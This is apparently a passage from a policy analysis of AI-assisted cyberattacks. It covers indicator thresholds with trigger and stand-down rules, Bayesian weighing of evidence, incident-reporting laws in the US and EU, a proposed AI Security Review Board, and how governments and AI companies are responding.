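|---|---|---|---|---|---|
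| A model's hacking ability | Developers, government testers | A developer cannot rule out that a model meets its top threshold* | The tests had no active defenders | Limit access to the model; start slow work such as replacing old equipment | Harder tests rule it out, or tested safeguards are in place |
| Help for novices in biology | Developers that run trials | Novices do more than 2.8 times as well with the model* | The trial measured written plans, not laboratory skill | Restrict biological help | A large laboratory trial finds much less uplift |
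| Requests for lateral movement | AI companies | More than 36 of 400 banned accounts in six months | Better detection | Run an old detector on the same records; review the accounts by hand | Fewer than 31 in each of the next two half-years |
| Unskilled users working inside networks | AI companies, with victims' help | One case in which prompts and a victim's logs match | The user hid their experience | Warn similar organisations; block the method | Investigators find that the user already had the skill |
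| Exploited zero-days | Security firms, software vendors | 22 or more in two months out of three | Better detection, or flaws that come in clusters | Find out when the attacks began and who carried them out | Three months in a row below 15 |
| Time from fix to exploit | Security firms, software vendors | Attackers exploit a program the company uses before its next patching round | The flaw was unusually easy to exploit | Patch at once or disconnect the server | The fix is in place and a search finds no intruder |
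| Takeover of a network with staff on watch | Victims and their security firms | Two cases with separate evidence | Staff missed an ordinary alarm | Require human approval for risky actions | Staff stop an attack at that speed in a drill |

OpenAI used the first sourced level for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. The second is the highest uplift Anthropic considered acceptable when it tested Claude Opus 4. The lateral-movement trigger is just above what chance would usually produce at the rate Guru and colleagues observed, but they did not propose a trigger themselves.

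A trigger is weaker evidence when an innocent explanation is more likely. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 5% chance that attackers have changed how they work, and that such a change would give a 40% chance of more than 36 accounts. If nothing has changed, the chance of that many is about 2%. Seeing more than 36 accounts should then raise the company's estimate from 5% to about 50%. But if the company has just improved its detectors, and this raises the chance of an innocent result that high to 10%, the estimate should rise only to 17%. Reviewing the accounts takes little enough effort to be worthwhile in both cases. A restriction that requires an estimate of at least 30% is justified only in the first case.

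Stand-down conditions prevent emergency measures from continuing just because nobody wants to be the one who ends them. The lateral-movement row uses a lower number for standing down than for the trigger, since otherwise an ordinary fluctuation between 36 and 37 accounts could switch the response on and off. The decision rule for starting a measure also applies to ending it. If extra night staff cost $100,000 a month and would prevent $2 million a month in losses from a real threat, the company should keep them until the probability that the threat is real falls below 5%.

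A month without detected attacks is usually a poor reason to end an emergency measure, because attackers may have gone unnoticed. It is better to wait for either evidence that the alarm was false or a permanent defence that makes the measure unnecessary. For example, a hospital that has moved its old equipment to a separate network can end its emergency night shifts, even if attackers are no less capable than before.

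### Indicators that share a source

Two signs on the watch list can reach their trigger levels for the same reason. For example, an AI company that improves its detectors may find more lateral movement and more unskilled intruders in the same month. An analyst who counts these as independent signs could mistake better detection for strong evidence that attackers have changed.

Suppose a company puts the probability of a new capability at 1%, then reads two reports, each four times as likely to appear if the capability exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to about 14%, above the 5% threshold for emergency patching. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability is about 4%, and the company should not patch yet. If it mistakenly treated the reports as independent, it would spend $1 million on patching before the evidence justified it.

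To avoid this, analysts can group indicators by who collected the data and give each group one combined weight. Google supplied much of the public evidence from autumn 2026, including the August zero-day count, the six-hour theft and exploit_agent, so that evidence belongs in one group. Evidence from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, belongs in another. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency had itself "observed and responded to numerous incidents" that involved agent toolkits and affected federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

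CISA's evidence makes it much more likely that these toolkits are widely used. It is less useful for judging whether they provide a new capability, because the agency said they let hackers carry out more attacks, in more ways and at higher speed.

### Who has to report what

Better evidence depends partly on what the law requires companies to report. Some laws apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, called frontier models, and others apply to victims of attacks.

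| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 | Does it ask victims whether attackers used AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | In force since January | No, it covers developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, it covers developers |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | No, it covers developers |
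| EU's NIS2 directive | Organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force through national laws | No |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators in critical sectors | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | Awaiting a final rule | Unknown, because the final text is not public |

The California law is aimed at catastrophic risks, which an analysis by a California Assembly committee describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would probably not have required a report, since it led to a handful of break-ins and no known deaths. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, because one death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure can be enough. A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers two to 15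 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

The public will learn little from California's reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state's emergency office will publish only an annual summary without names. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An annual summary is too slow a warning if attackers can start misusing a capability within months of a convincing test. But state officials may pass individual reports to the federal government.

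New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is one of the main differences from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The last item could help distinguish misuse by outsiders from accidents like the breach of Hugging Face, but it would not show what an attacker could have done without the model.

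American victims do not yet have to meet the 72-hour reporting deadline in the 2022 critical-infrastructure law, because CISA has not finished the detailed rule, which was due in October 2025. CISA held public meetings on the rule in June 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) examines them for clues to the final version. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies object to the number of organisations covered, the short deadlines and the overlap with other reporting laws, among other things (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

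CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. It records whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking techniques or an insider, and uses ATT&CK terms for what the victim observed. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that consistent terms should help analysts connect attacks on different organisations. Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI. ATT&CK terms can't fill this gap while ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration.

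It would help if the form included the question "What evidence, if any, suggests that the attackers used AI?" The answer choices could be prompts, an agent's instruction files, malware that contacts a model, and "unknown". A yes-or-no question would produce worse data, because most victims would have to guess and many would have just read news about AI attacks. CISA estimates that the form takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete, so an optional question would add little work.

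New reporting laws can also distort the indicators. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. More zero-days may therefore become known, even if attackers use no more of them than before.

### A board to investigate AI attacks

Incident reports arrive while victims are still recovering, so they rarely explain how much AI contributed. Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board to investigate selected incidents in depth, starting with cyberattacks. They model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that the Trump administration dissolved. After Chinese state hackers got into US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, that board found a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The company said it was working on all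 16 of the board's recommendations.

The old board had part-time members, little money and no power to demand evidence. Egan and Nie want the new one to have full-time experts, its own budget and the power to subpoena companies' records. It could then compare the prompts an AI company holds with the victim's logs. It might also learn who the attackers were and what they had failed to do before, which the published accounts of the four attacks compared earlier mostly leave out.

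Cost is probably the weakest objection to the board. A staff of 40 might cost $12 million a year. If the board's findings had a 5% chance each year of helping to avert a $1 billion loss, the expected benefit would be $50 million a year. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, because the experts who can reconstruct an agent's attack are the same ones victims need during the next attack.

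Secrecy is harder to deal with because other attackers can learn from a public account how investigators detected an attack, and the account can also reveal an intelligence source or a company's trade secrets. The board could publish its judgement about AI's role and keep the technical evidence confidential. But outsiders could not then check that judgement, which was Kevin Beaumont's complaint about Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign.

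Companies also fear that anything they disclose will help somebody sue or fine them. A subpoena can produce documents, but it can't make employees speak frankly, and it may encourage them to write less down. Australia's new review board avoids assigning fault for this reason. Egan and Nie want legal protection for companies that share information, but they also want the board to hold companies accountable, and those aims conflict when the most useful information is about a company's own mistake.

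The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies that share details of threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups had asked Congress to renew it for ten years.

A review board would also be too slow to raise an alarm. When Australia's online census crashed in 2016, people suspected a foreign government. After months of work, investigators instead found poor preparation and an amateur attack. Analysts can still use such late findings to correct the innocent explanations and trigger levels on a watch list before the next incident.

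### Matching the government's response to the evidence

In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) present a framework from the US research organisation RAND to help governments decide how to act on such findings, with guiding questions for seven areas of policy: work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. They advise officials to prepare for AI-run attacks even though nobody knows exactly what they will be able to do or when.

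Different responses require different evidence. A government can privately warn power companies about a new kind of attack without knowing who is behind it, and can withdraw the warning if it was wrong. Financial sanctions and military retaliation require strong evidence of the attacker's identity, because a mistake could punish the wrong country and start a conflict. Whether the attacker used AI matters less for these decisions, since a state that shuts down a hospital is responsible for the damage whichever tools it used.

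Hodgson and colleagues also recommend more war games, more AI expertise in government, stronger critical infrastructure and careful use of AI in defence. The first two can be quite cheap, and a war game can expose problems such as two agencies each expecting the other to issue a warning. Strengthening infrastructure costs far more, and the companies that own it may object to paying for protection that mostly benefits the public. Secrecy can also make infrastructure harder to protect, because staff at a water company, for example, may not be allowed to read a classified warning.

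The White House set up a task force on AI security in 2026 without CISA. Experts are concerned that this could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Congress is divided over what else to do. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats favoured new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White) reports that subcommittee members indicated that current law might be enough.

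### What has changed since the 2026 findings

Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used its study of banned accounts to update its automated filters so that they catch the techniques most common among high-risk users. On its most capable models, the company now blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, whereas an account ban may come only after the damage is done. It has also discussed with MITRE how ATT&CK could record agents' behaviour.

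These changes will affect Anthropic's own indicators. If the filters block more requests for lateral movement, successful requests could fall while attempts keep rising, so Anthropic should count both. If successful requests fall while attempts hold steady, that would suggest the filters work. If attempts fall, attackers may have given up or moved to another model.

OpenAI's April plan is meant to reduce that uncertainty by having AI companies share signs of abuse through the Frontier Model Forum or a similar body. OpenAI also suggests that the government run a centre where AI companies and cloud providers exchange warnings in real time. If Anthropic banned a gang on Monday and OpenAI saw the same gang's internet addresses on Tuesday, the companies would know that it had switched services.

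In its alert of 30 November, CISA recommends that defenders adopt the same protections as before, but more urgently. That is sensible where the old protections still work. A company that takes a month to install fixes should speed up whether attackers have a new capability or are only faster, so it doesn't need to settle that question first. The distinction matters more for expensive changes that help only against a new capability, such as rebuilding a network so that an intruder with a zero-day can't reach the most valuable files.
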